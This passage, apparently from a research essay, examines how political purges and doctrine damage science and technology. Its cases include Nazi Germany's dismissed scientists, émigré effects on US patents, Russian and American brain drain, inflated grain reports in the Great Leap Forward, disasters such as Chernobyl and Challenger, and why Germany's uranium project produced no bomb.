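| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

A few people, such as Albert Einstein, Max Born and Erwin Schrödinger, account for much of the physics figure. Waldinger counts citations up to the present, so the last column includes recognition that came long afterwards.

### Students, colleagues and successors

Strong departments attract good students, money and equipment, so comparing them with weak ones can't show how much the professors themselves contribute. The 1933 law removed scientists for reasons unrelated to their departments' prospects, and some departments lost many scientists while others lost none. Economists can therefore treat the law as a natural experiment and compare how the two groups changed after 1933.

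Waldinger (2010) studied 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. He compared students in departments that lost professors with students in departments that did not, and measured a department's quality by how often other scientists cited its professors' papers. An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points. On average, 24% of students published in a top journal and 19% became full professors. The results held when he left out the Jewish students, whose own careers the Nazis had disrupted.

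These figures measure the effect of average faculty quality, which did not always fall when professors left. It rose in 10 of the 18 mathematics departments with dismissals, because the professors who left had been cited less than those who stayed. The harm to students was concentrated in universities such as Göttingen and Berlin, where the leaders of the field had taught.

*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012) tracked physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. It found that scientists who lost colleagues in their own department published no less than those who did not, even when the lost colleagues were among the best in the field. Waldinger's 2008 draft of the paper reports one exception. Losing a co-author of average quality cut a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had collaborated recently.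 Waldinger left this result out of the published abstract, so it deserves less weight than the main finding.

Even if the remaining scientists worked as well as before, the damage continued after the universities had filled the vacancies. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of German universities. Bombers could not aim at particular buildings, so chance largely determined which chemistry and physics institutes were destroyed. The 2012 draft covers 105 science departments in Germany and Austria at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, 35 years after the regime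 fell.

The damage lasted mainly because departments that had lost their best scientists appointed weaker ones, who presumably made weaker appointments in turn. Waldinger estimates in a draft paper that the affected departments published 9,576 fewer papers in top journals between 1933 and 1980, a loss of about a third. The dismissed scientists themselves published only 1,181 such papers over the same period. He estimates the loss from bombing at 1,028 papers.

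The totals are less certain than the comparison between people and buildings. They add up differences between departments over almost half a century, and a good physicist who avoided Göttingen may have gone to Munich instead, in which case Germany as a whole lost less than Göttingen did. But these differences also leave out any harm that affected every department equally, such as foreign students no longer coming to Germany.

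#### A department that loses a fifth of its staff

The average department in Waldinger's data had about ten scientists in 1931. If the effect is linear, so that each tenth of the staff lost lowers output by 0.2 standard deviations, a department that lost two of its ten scientists would produce 0.4 standard deviations less. If departments' output followed a bell curve, this would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 34th percentile. If the effect of losing buildings is also linear, the destruction of a fifth of them would lower output by 0.1 standard deviations, and only for about a decade.

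The assumption fails if the two scientists are unequal. Waldinger estimates in a draft that losing one scientist in the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. If one of the two scientists who left was in the top 5% and the other was ordinary, the loss is roughly 0.9 to 1.8 standard deviations instead of 0.4. A regime that drives out a small percentage of its scientists may therefore suffer little or a great deal, depending on who they are.

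### What the rival gained

Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated. Secrecy makes it hard to measure the effect of the physicists who joined the American bomb project, so *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) studied chemistry, where inventors usually take out patents. According to a 2013 draft of the paper, 93 of the 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria lost their posts, and 26 of them later worked in the United States. The paper compared American patents from 1920 to 1970 in 60 technical fields where the émigrés held patents with those in 106 fields where only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

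The émigrés may have chosen fields that were about to grow, so Moser and colleagues repeated the estimate using the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody could have picked a subject with American prospects in mind. The estimated increase was larger, at 71%. They think the simple comparison gives too low a figure because Britain had first choice of the most prominent refugees and because antisemitism kept others out of promising fields in America. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. The estimates shrink most when the calculation accounts for each field's own trend from before 1933, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

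American chemists already active in the émigrés' fields did not patent more than before. The increase in patents came from newcomers, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. This fits the German evidence well, since established scientists in both countries carried on much as before. The dismissals mainly affected the next generation, which had fewer teachers in Germany and more in the United States.

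When scientists move to a rival country, their home country falls behind by more than the output it loses. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units of research, and scientists who account for 10 units leave the first. If these scientists give up research, the first country produces 90 units and the second 100, a gap of 10. If they resume their work in the second country, its output rises to 110 and the gap is 20. The gap grows further if the émigrés also draw new people into research there, as the chemists did.

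The transfer of scientists to Germany's rivals was incomplete. As many of the dismissed chemists went to Britain as to the United States, but others went to countries such as Turkey that were not competing with Germany at the frontier. American consuls were slow to issue visas, and many universities were reluctant to hire Jews. New arrivals can also crowd out scientists already there. Moser and colleagues cite research by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived in their fields, possibly because the two groups were competing for journal space and resources.

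### Exit bans and replacements

A government can stop its scientists from leaving. In 1934 the Soviet authorities refused to let the physicist Pyotr Kapitza return to his laboratory in Cambridge after a visit home. They built him an institute in Moscow and bought his equipment from Cambridge, and he continued the research on very low temperatures that later won him a Nobel Prize. The ban kept his skills from a rival, but the Soviet Union benefited from them because it gave him the institute. An exit ban would have helped Nazi Germany much less, because the regime barred the dismissed scientists who remained from using university laboratories. A ban could have kept such scientists from working for Britain and America, but Germany would still have lost their research.

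Travel bans also limit what scientists learn from foreign colleagues and give those already abroad a reason not to come home. Making foreign contacts dangerous can have part of the same effect. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that the Russian authorities had begun collecting personal information on scholars in contact with foreigners, at a time when arrests for treason and espionage were rising and several scientists had gone to prison.

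The other remedy is to train replacements, but this is slow. The mathematicians in Waldinger's 2010 study took on average more than seven years from starting university to finishing a doctorate. It is also easier to restore the number of scientists than their quality. The scientific staff of German and Austrian universities grew greatly after the war, yet the departments that had lost people in the 1930s still lagged behind. A regime that expels its best teachers damages its ability to train their replacements. One that loses mainly average researchers, or keeps enough leading ones to train the next generation, should recover sooner.

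### Russia since 2022

Russia has lost scientists since its invasion of Ukraine, but far more slowly than Germany did after 1933. *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers* (Lovakov, 2025) inferred moves from the addresses that scientists give in their publications, and found that Russia lost about 0.8% of its active researchers a year, net of arrivals, from 2022 to 2024. That is roughly 2.4% in three years, whereas Germany dismissed between 13% and 18% of its physicists, chemists and mathematicians in two years. However, the worst-hit fields in Russia included physics, computer science and mathematics, which matter most for advanced weapons and computing.

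Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, used a different database and counted more than 5,500 scholars who had left Russia and published abroad in 2023. Departures had already begun to rise around 2020. The count probably misses many young people, because it includes only scholars who had published before 2014. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) describes top students planning careers abroad before they graduate. Ding also notes that Russia attracts scholars from neighbouring countries and that some Russians abroad have returned because of sanctions.

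Many of these scientists went to countries that are not Russia's adversaries. Lovakov finds that most went to Germany, the United States and Switzerland, but that Armenia, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are becoming important destinations. Ding lists China among the main destinations, while Lovakov finds no significant increase in moves there. Both may be right, since Ding's list covers the years since 2014 and Lovakov measures the change after the invasion.

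The Russian figures are also a poor measure of how many scientists a country loses because of doctrine. Researchers left to escape repression, but also because the war and sanctions had cut them off from foreign equipment, databases and joint projects, so a government with no official ideology would also have lost scientists if it had started the same war.

### The United States and China

Politics can drive scientists out of democracies too. Since 2025 the Trump administration has disrupted federal research grants and sought more political influence over which projects receive money. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* that the total number of departures cannot be measured. But physicists who finished doctorates in 2025 left the country at the highest rate in 30 years, according to the American Institute of Physics. In another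 survey, early-career biomedical scientists were about 20 percentage points less likely to say they would stay than they remembered being six months earlier. Memories of past intentions are unreliable, though, and people who say they may leave often stay. A White House spokesperson told Ramakrishnan that the president was ending waste and funding "real science".

These losses weaken the argument that dogmatic states fall behind, which depends on a difference between those states and their rivals, but they do not yet show that the difference has disappeared. The United States has not purged its universities by ancestry, and nobody has measured how good the departing scientists are. In Germany, the quality of the scientists who left mattered more than their number.

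Return migration to China could weaken the argument further, but there is little good evidence of its size. Althaus and Harris's figure implies that up to three in ten Chinese students who earn American doctorates in science and engineering leave the United States. China sends so many students that even this minority could give it many scientists trained at the frontier. The online database *America's Brain Drain*, by Scientists Leaving USA, lists individual moves, including those of the chemist Jianguo Mei from Purdue University to Zhejiang University and the neuroscientist Xiao-Jing Wang from New York University to the University of Hong Kong. Because it records only departures from the United States, it cannot show whether more scientists are moving to China than leaving it.

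Where scientists go affects the balance between rival states as much as their leaving does. The same database lists Eric Kort, an atmospheric chemist who left the University of Michigan for a Max Planck Institute in Germany. The United States lost Kort to another democracy, whereas Mei's move strengthens America's main competitor.

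## False reports and technological disasters

Scientists who stay at their posts are of little use to a government that never hears what they know. False reporting often begins with a target set by official doctrine or a leader's promise, so anyone who misses it looks disloyal. A village official who falls short reports slightly more than the truth. His superior, who has the same target to meet, adds a little more before passing the figure up, and the leader uses the inflated figure to plan the next year.

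Small exaggerations compound as reports pass up a hierarchy. If a district harvests 100 tonnes of grain and each of five layers of officials adds 10%, the capital receives a figure of 100 × 1.1⁵, or about 161 tonnes. A government that takes 30% of the reported harvest will then collect 48 tonnes, nearly half of the real harvest, even though no official added more than 10%. A leader could correct the figure if he knew how much each layer added, but in practice he doesn't, and officials who expect him to discount their figures have a reason to add more.

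### Fear and ignorance

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the problem its usual name, the "dictator's dilemma", in a 1998 book. The more a ruler threatens people, the less they dare to tell him anything unwelcome, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from that book, gives the example of Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing and entered musical contests as emperor. Another economist, Timur Kuran, calls hiding one's real opinions under social pressure "preference falsification". When many people do it at once, a regime can look popular until shortly before it falls. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania apparently had no idea how much his people disliked him until four days before his death in December 1989.

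Both theories are about political support. Wintrobe (2001) defines the dilemma as a dictator's insecurity about how much support he really has. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) restates the idea as a formal model and adds that repression can leave the opposition just as unsure of the dictator's popularity. That may help him, since people who think they are alone are less likely to rebel. Ignorance of technical facts has no such advantage, because a faulty reactor is just as dangerous if nobody mentions the fault. But technical facts are easier to check than loyalty. An inspector can weigh grain, so a large error about the harvest can last only if the usual checks have stopped working.

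### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

The checks stopped working in China in 1958. Mao had forced the senior colleagues who doubted his economic plans to confess their errors, and the party had removed cautious provincial leaders. On 8 June, officials at a commune in Henan announced a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare, roughly what Lysenko had once promised Stalin. By late September, a claim from Qinghai had put the wheat yield there at 64 tonnes per hectare, and officials in Guangdong had claimed about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare.

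Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, compared the harvests that 22 provinces reported for 1958 with the real ones. Every province had exaggerated, by between 13.4% (Jilin) and 307.8% (Shandong). This spread made discounting the reports nearly useless. If Beijing had halved every figure, it would have been right about Sichuan, which had reported double its harvest, but it would have estimated Jilin's harvest at 57% of its real size and Shandong's at 204%. Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier for agriculture, tried to allow for exaggeration. In November 1958 he told Mao to expect 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million, but the harvest was about 200 million.

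The leaders acted on these numbers. They worried about what to do with the surplus, and Mao proposed planting less grain to rest the soil. The sown area fell by about a tenth in 1959. Output was already dropping because millions of farm workers had left for industry and collective farming gave the rest little reason to work. Output that year was 15% lower than in 1958, but the state collected more grain (the draft gives the increase as both 10% and 14.5%) and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960.

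Beijing had few other ways to learn the truth. It had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage, and newspapers reported record harvests. Local governments controlled the statistical offices. Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistical bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

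#### Did Beijing know?

To find out who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues examined how each level of government handled grain between 1954 and 1966. The central government decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to hungry peasants. In 1959, the worse the famine in a province, the more grain its officials sold back. The central government did not begin to spare the worst-hit provinces until 1961. The pattern held under four measures of the famine's severity.

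This is good evidence that provincial officials knew, but weaker evidence that Beijing did not, because a government that knew and didn't care would have moved grain in the same way. Fan and colleagues reply that Beijing had reduced its demands on flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956, and that no government aware of a shortage would have cut the sown area. But Mao proposed that cut in 1958, so it is evidence of what he believed before the worst of the famine, but little evidence of what he knew in 1960.

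Some historians who have worked in the archives think the leaders knew about the famine. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, writes that Mao received many reports of the horror and pressed for more grain anyway. He quotes Mao as telling a secret meeting in March 1959 that it was better to "let half of the people die" so that the rest could eat, though others read the remark as a metaphor for cancelling industrial projects. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, likewise argues that the failure of the Great Leap was quickly evident and that officials purposefully ignored it. Fan and colleagues mention that a few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959. The central government told the provinces to deal with the shortages, and some months later the provinces replied that everything was under control. The leaders probably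 had some true reports among many false ones and preferred the false ones. In 1959 Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the inflated figures, and after that few officials would have risked sending him accurate reports.

Central planning may have caused part of the disaster without any lying. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* estimates that the country produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive, yet regions that grew more food per head had higher death rates. If the government set quotas in advance and could not easily gather new information when harvests fell, honest officials could still have taken too much grain from those regions. But rigid planning can hardly be the whole explanation, because the quotas had adjusted to the floods of the mid-1950s.

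### Growth figures and night-time lights

The Great Leap was an extreme case, but dictatorships seem to exaggerate in ordinary years too. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night, which rises with economic activity and is hard to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies report more growth than democracies do, even after Martinez allows for other differences between the countries. He estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy whose economy grows by 3% a year would report about 4%. After 20 years, its official output would be about 22% too high.

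Governments exaggerate more when they have more reason to or face fewer constraints. In *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance*, an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez adds that autocracies inflate public investment and government consumption but avoid inflating figures that outsiders can verify, such as foreign trade.

Democracies are the baseline in this comparison, and they aren't perfectly honest either. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors used the same kind of satellite data to study democracies and found that overstating growth by 1% tends to precede a gain of about 0.5% in voters' support for the government. So the 35% is best read as the exaggeration autocracies add to what is normal in democracies. It also measures only what governments publish, and a leader who deceives the public may have accurate figures in private. But honest statisticians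 can be severely punished under a dictator. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, the Soviet state executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their findings. Martinez compares regimes by how authoritarian they are, so his result doesn't show whether an official doctrine makes the exaggeration worse.

### Three disasters

#### The Nedelin explosion, 1960

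Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet Union's strategic missile forces, wanted to test a new missile, the R-16, before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November 1960. The original target date was July 1961, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs the events at the test range in Kazakhstan from documents and witnesses' accounts. On 23 October the crew fuelled the missile, found a leak, and then damaged the missile further through a faulty control panel. The missile could now stand fuelled for no more than two days. The range's commander, Konstantin Gerchik, later said that his team had proposed draining it and taking it off the pad, but that their superiors refused. Nedelin reportedly shouted that there would be no chance to do that in a nuclear war.

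The next day the Kremlin telephoned at least twice to ask when the missile would fly. Nedelin went to the pad and sat 15 to 20 metres from it. Safety rules required everyone without a task there to leave, but neither Gerchik nor the officer in charge of testing felt able to enforce them against their chief. About 250 people were near the missile when technicians reset a switch that someone had left in the wrong position, and an engine started. The explosion killed 92 people, including Nedelin.

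False reports had little to do with the Nedelin disaster. The people in charge knew about the leak and the damage, and Nedelin, who could have stopped the launch, was sitting beside the missile. The crew had no power to contradict him and too little time to work safely. Secrecy caused harm afterwards, when officials at first refused to tell the hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors. Newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and no Soviet publication corrected the story until 1989. The investigators were fairly frank in their secret report, however. They blamed overconfident managers and a fault in the control system, called for more testing and better safety measures, and punished nobody.

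#### The Banqiao dam, 1975

Engineers completed the Banqiao dam in Henan in 1952 and later strengthened it so much that people called it the "Iron Dam". They had designed it to withstand 53 centimetres of rain in three days, which they expected once in 1,000 years. In August 1975 a typhoon stalled over the region and dropped about 45 centimetres on the first day, and the rain continued for two more. Silt kept the gates from opening fully. The flood reached the dam's offices and cut the telephone lines, so the staff could neither ask for instructions nor send a warning. Officials assessing the danger overlooked Banqiao because of its reputation. The dam gave way early on 8 August, and 61 other dams in the province failed in the same storm.

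The government hydrologist Chen Xing had criticised the policy of storing as much water as possible behind ever larger dams. In 1958 he designed a dam at nearby Suya Lake with twelve gates, but a provincial official called this too conservative and cut the number to five. The authorities then labelled Chen a "right-wing opportunist" and removed him from his job. His case is the best evidence that politics weakened Chinese dams, but it concerns a different dam from Banqiao, which was built before the Great Leap. Banqiao's designers had few rainfall records to work from, as dam builders did everywhere at the time, and the telephone lines would have failed under any government.

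The secrecy after the failures is easier to blame on the regime. Graham (2010) notes in *The Banqiao and Shimantan Dam Failures* that information about them was hidden from the outside world for two decades, and estimates of the dead still range from 26,000 to 230,000. When Human Rights Watch publicised the disaster in 1995, it wrote that hardly anyone beyond the party's top leaders and elite hydrologists had known of it. China had kept building dams, and the eight senior Chinese experts who gave the highest estimate thought that more than a third of the country's dams were unsafe.

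#### Chernobyl, 1986

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 had a fault in its control rods, which operators lower into the core to slow the nuclear reaction. If the rods had been fully withdrawn, lowering them could at first speed up the reaction in the bottom of the core, so pressing the emergency button, which lowered the rods, could make an accident worse. Engineers had discovered the fault in late 1983 while starting up that reactor and another new one at Ignalina in Lithuania.

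According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the chief designer told the other plants about the rods and promised restrictions and design changes. But he made no changes, the operating instructions stayed as they were, and the matter was apparently forgotten because most people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The report therefore only partly supports the charge, often made, that the designers hid the problem from the operators. The plant's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, accuses the designers of concealing faults they knew about.

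An earlier accident is a clearer case of concealment. In 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad suffered fuel damage and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, although experts inside the responsible ministry understood that the design was at fault and recommended a faster emergency system. Nobody told the operators of the other reactors. The Chernobyl staff also did not know that a rule about keeping some rods in the core was essential for safety. They thought it served mainly to keep the power evenly distributed. The body that supervised nuclear safety was in a weak position to press the designers because until 1984 it belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

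In August 1986 Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the Chernobyl accident through an improbable series of violations. They conceded some design flaws, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. They did not reveal the fault in the control rods, which Soviet experts first acknowledged in 1987. After a Soviet commission published a much harsher account of the design in 1991, the IAEA's advisers accepted that several of the supposed violations had broken no rule. They still judged that the operators had acted recklessly by changing the test on the spot.

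### Challenger

Three months before Chernobyl, on 28 January 1986, the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had worried about the seals for months. The evening before the launch, they advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and the officials who made the final decision never learned of the dispute. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission of inquiry, also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000.

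The United States had free elections and a free press, but the warning about Challenger still did not reach the people who needed it. Thiokol's engineers risked their careers, while a Soviet officer or a Chinese official might have risked much more, but the milder threat was enough to stop the warning. NASA had promised a busy schedule of flights, Thiokol wanted to please NASA, and each level of management had a reason to pass on good news.

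The difference came afterwards. Within two weeks *The New York Times* had published internal NASA warnings about the seals. The engineers testified in public that managers had overruled them, and in June the presidential commission published its findings on both the joint and the decision to launch. NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly again until September 1988. But the reform did not last, and in 2003 the agency lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after managers had again grown used to a known defect, foam breaking off the fuel tank during launch.

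### Doctrine, secrecy, hierarchy and haste

Challenger shows that hierarchy and haste can cause such a disaster without doctrine. They also explain most of what went wrong on Nedelin's launch pad. The deadline there was a revolutionary anniversary, but democratic governments set symbolic deadlines too. At Chernobyl the main faults were secrecy and a ministry that supervised itself. Marxist doctrine did not address control rods, and a dictatorship with no ideology could have had the same faults.

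Doctrine did the most damage in the Great Leap Forward, because the harvest was supposed to prove that Mao's policy was right. An official who reported a poor crop was also criticising the policy, whereas a Thiokol engineer who doubted a rubber seal was not challenging American democracy. Chen Xing's dismissal is a case similar to the Great Leap. An official creed thus makes more ordinary facts dangerous to report, especially those about the leader's favourite projects.

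A few famous accidents cannot show whether dictatorships have more accidents than other states. That comparison requires rates, such as deaths per launch or per reactor, which are hard to calculate because secretive states hide their failures. A disaster also does not necessarily put a country behind its rivals. The Soviet Union still deployed the R-16 after its accident, and within six weeks of the Chernobyl explosion Soviet engineers had announced the main technical measures to make the remaining reactors safer. They could act so quickly because colleagues had proposed several of them years earlier.

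## Why the German uranium project produced no bomb

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the outbreak of war the German army had the world's first military office for nuclear research. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, its scientists had neither a bomb nor a working reactor. The army had given modern physicists the leading role in the research, and it withdrew in 1942 because it did not expect a bomb in time for the war. Althaus and Harris, like many other writers, blame the failure partly on the Nazis' rejection of modern physics as "Jewish", but that explanation fits this history badly. Historians still disagree about whether the scientists wanted a bomb and how hard they worked for one.

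### From Berlin to Haigerloch

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Straßmann found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Lise Meitner, a physicist of Jewish descent who had worked with Hahn until she fled to Sweden in 1938, explained the result with her nephew, Otto Frisch. In April 1939 the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck told the army that fission might make a powerful explosive. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant, 2002) describes his motive as practical. Harteck recalled that pure science got no support in Germany, while the army had money.

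In September 1939 Army Ordnance, the office that developed the army's weapons, took over uranium research and called up leading physicists, including Heisenberg. It also requisitioned the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. The institute's Dutch director, Peter Debye, left for the United States rather than become a German citizen, and an army physicist, Kurt Diebner, replaced him. In December Heisenberg reported that a reactor was possible and that uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, could make an explosive far stronger than any known. But separating it from ordinary uranium would take an enormous industrial effort. In the summer of 1940 his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that a reactor would create a new element that might also serve as an explosive and would be easier to extract than uranium-235. The element that fits this description is now called plutonium.

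In December 1941, as the German advance on Moscow was failing, Army Ordnance had to concentrate on weapons that would be ready within about nine months. The physicists presented their results to officials in February 1942, and the army handed the project to the Reich Research Council, a civilian funding body. In June the physicists met Albert Speer, the new armaments minister. According to the introduction to GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, they told him that building a bomb with the resources at hand would take at least three to five years. Speer decided against an industrial effort but continued to support a small reactor.

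In mid-1942, German reactor research was roughly level with American research. That May, Heisenberg and Robert Döpel measured a slight multiplication of neutrons in a test assembly in Leipzig, about a month before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago got a similar result. Fermi achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction that December, and the Germans never did. Bombing drove Heisenberg's institute from Berlin to southern Germany, where it ran its last experiment early in 1945, in a rock cellar at Haigerloch. The experiment came close to a self-sustaining reaction, but the German assemblies had no control rods, and Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, think that such a reaction would have killed the experimenters.

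### The V-2 and the scale of the effort

Germany's other new weapon, the V-2 rocket, received about 200 times as much money. The costs below come from Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*

| Programme | Approximate cost | Workforce |
|---|---|---|
| German uranium project | 10 million marks | Fewer than 100 |
| V-2 rocket | 2 billion marks | A small group of engineers and about 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers |
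| Manhattan Project (the American-led bomb programme) | 2 billion dollars | About 125,000 at its peak |

The Manhattan Project cost 500 times as much as the German project, at the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar. The electricity for one American uranium plant cost nearly 8 million dollars, more than Germany spent on all its uranium research.

The German economy was less than half the size of the American one, so the V-2 took about the same share of German output as the bomb took of American output. A fanatical regime could evidently pay for a new kind of weapon and mass-produce it at more than 600 a month. Popp and colleagues write that Speer started the V-2 programme only after he had given up on an atomic bomb in June 1942. That can be true only of mass production, because the army had been developing rockets since the early 1930s. Its engineers could improve a known technology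 step by step and show officials a rocket in flight, whereas the uranium researchers had nothing comparable to show.

Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp and other forced labourers built the rockets. The conditions in which the regime kept them killed about 20,000, a third of the workforce. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, feared that Germany might use forced labour in the same way to produce plutonium quickly, without safety precautions. But prisoners could only assemble a weapon that engineers had designed, and Germany had no design for a bomb.

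### Farm Hall and the claim of reluctance

From July 1945 to January 1946 the Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. The recordings are the best evidence of what the scientists knew about building a bomb, because the men had not yet learned how the Allies had built theirs. On 6 August they heard that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first suggested that some "dilettante in America" was bluffing.

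That evening Weizsäcker said the Germans had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn replied that he did not believe that, though he was thankful they had not succeeded. Heisenberg said he had been convinced they could build a reactor but had never thought they would make a bomb, and that "at the bottom of my heart I was really glad". He later told Hahn that they might have succeeded if they had wanted Hitler to win. According to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), Erich Bagge, one of the younger physicists, called Weizsäcker's claim absurd and said it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them.

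The physicist Max von Laue was held at Farm Hall although he had taken no part in the project. In 1959 he described how the group there worked out this version of events in conversations at the table. Weizsäcker led the discussions, Heisenberg was mostly silent, and Laue "did not hear the mention of any ethical point of view". Robert Jungk's bestseller *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns* (1956) made the story famous. According to the Deutsches Museum, it became more believable in 1957, when Heisenberg, Weizsäcker and 16 other scientists publicly refused to work on West German nuclear weapons.

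Most historians reject the claim that the physicists held back on principle. Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), ask why Weizsäcker volunteered his idea for a new explosive to the army in 1940 if he did not want a bomb. The claim also implies that the Germans knew how to build one, but the Farm Hall recordings indicate that they had not worked on the hard problems. Bernstein and Cassidy conclude that the scientists had convinced themselves that a bomb was not feasible in wartime Germany, partly for sound economic reasons and partly because they overestimated some technical difficulties.

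Heisenberg's defenders make a more modest claim. Gottstein (2016), a former colleague, denies in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945) Myths and Facts* that moral scruples, sabotage or incompetence stopped the project. He says Heisenberg was relieved when its cost spared him the choice between building a bomb and risking his life by refusing. Heisenberg told Jungk that he did not want people to think he had resisted Hitler. This is consistent with what he said at Farm Hall, but his relief at the decision not to build a bomb does not explain why it was made.

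In 2023 Popp and de Klerk revived the stronger claim, that Heisenberg, and to some extent Army Ordnance, deliberately avoided any success that might make politicians demand a bomb. They infer this from a dozen oddities, all of which slowed the work. In the spring of 1940, for instance, Harteck needed between 12 and 20 tonnes of uranium oxide for a cheap test of a chain reaction, and Heisenberg and Diebner sent him 185 kilograms. Heisenberg admitted after the war that he had opposed the experiment, but Kant writes that Harteck received all the uranium oxide available at the time. Rivalry and low priority could have caused most of the other delays. In their 2026 paper with Reed, Popp and de Klerk still stress the physicists' inactivity but write that nobody will ever know the reason for it.

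### Whether the scientists tried

The main dispute today is between Mark Walker, who has studied the project since the 1980s, and Popp and colleagues. They agree that the Nazi state never began the industrial effort a bomb required. Walker thinks the scientists were competent and made as much progress as they could with the materials available, and he leaves readers to decide whether that counts as trying to build a bomb. In the earlier *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), he called the project a nuclear weapons programme whose members knew what they were doing. Popp and colleagues reply that nobody ever started a bomb programme, so there was none to fail.

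Their argument depends on Germany's lack of a document like the memorandum that Frisch and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, wrote in Birmingham in March 1940. In a few days, the two physicists set out how a uranium bomb could work and what it would do. They underestimated the uranium it would need, but they gave British officials a basis for a decision. In Germany, Heisenberg's description of a uranium explosive filled half a page of a 42-page report on reactors. The German army's survey of the project in February 1942 drew on about 140 secret papers, none of them about plutonium or the workings of a bomb.

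The physicists also had plenty of time for other work. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and Heisenberg developed a new theory of elementary particles. Peierls read the journals for British intelligence and concluded that Germany had no crash programme.

At Farm Hall Heisenberg told Hahn that he had never calculated how much uranium a bomb would need, and his first estimate was far too high. Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, takes this as a sign that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb during the war. Walker attributes much of the scientists' confusion to vague news reports and to their wish to believe that the Americans had not completely outdone them. Within about a week Heisenberg presented a better but still inaccurate calculation. It seems he could have done the work during the war but had too little interest in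 it, or no order to do it.

Walker writes that in the summer of 1942 nobody in Britain or America fully understood the physics of a bomb either. In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, Reed (2025) objects that the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and two official reports of 1941 had already covered the main questions. The documents support Reed on this point. Nobody in Germany had worked out what a bomb would require, but the German work on reactors and uranium separation could eventually have contributed to one, and Kant argues that the scientists at the February 1942 meeting must have known that it could.

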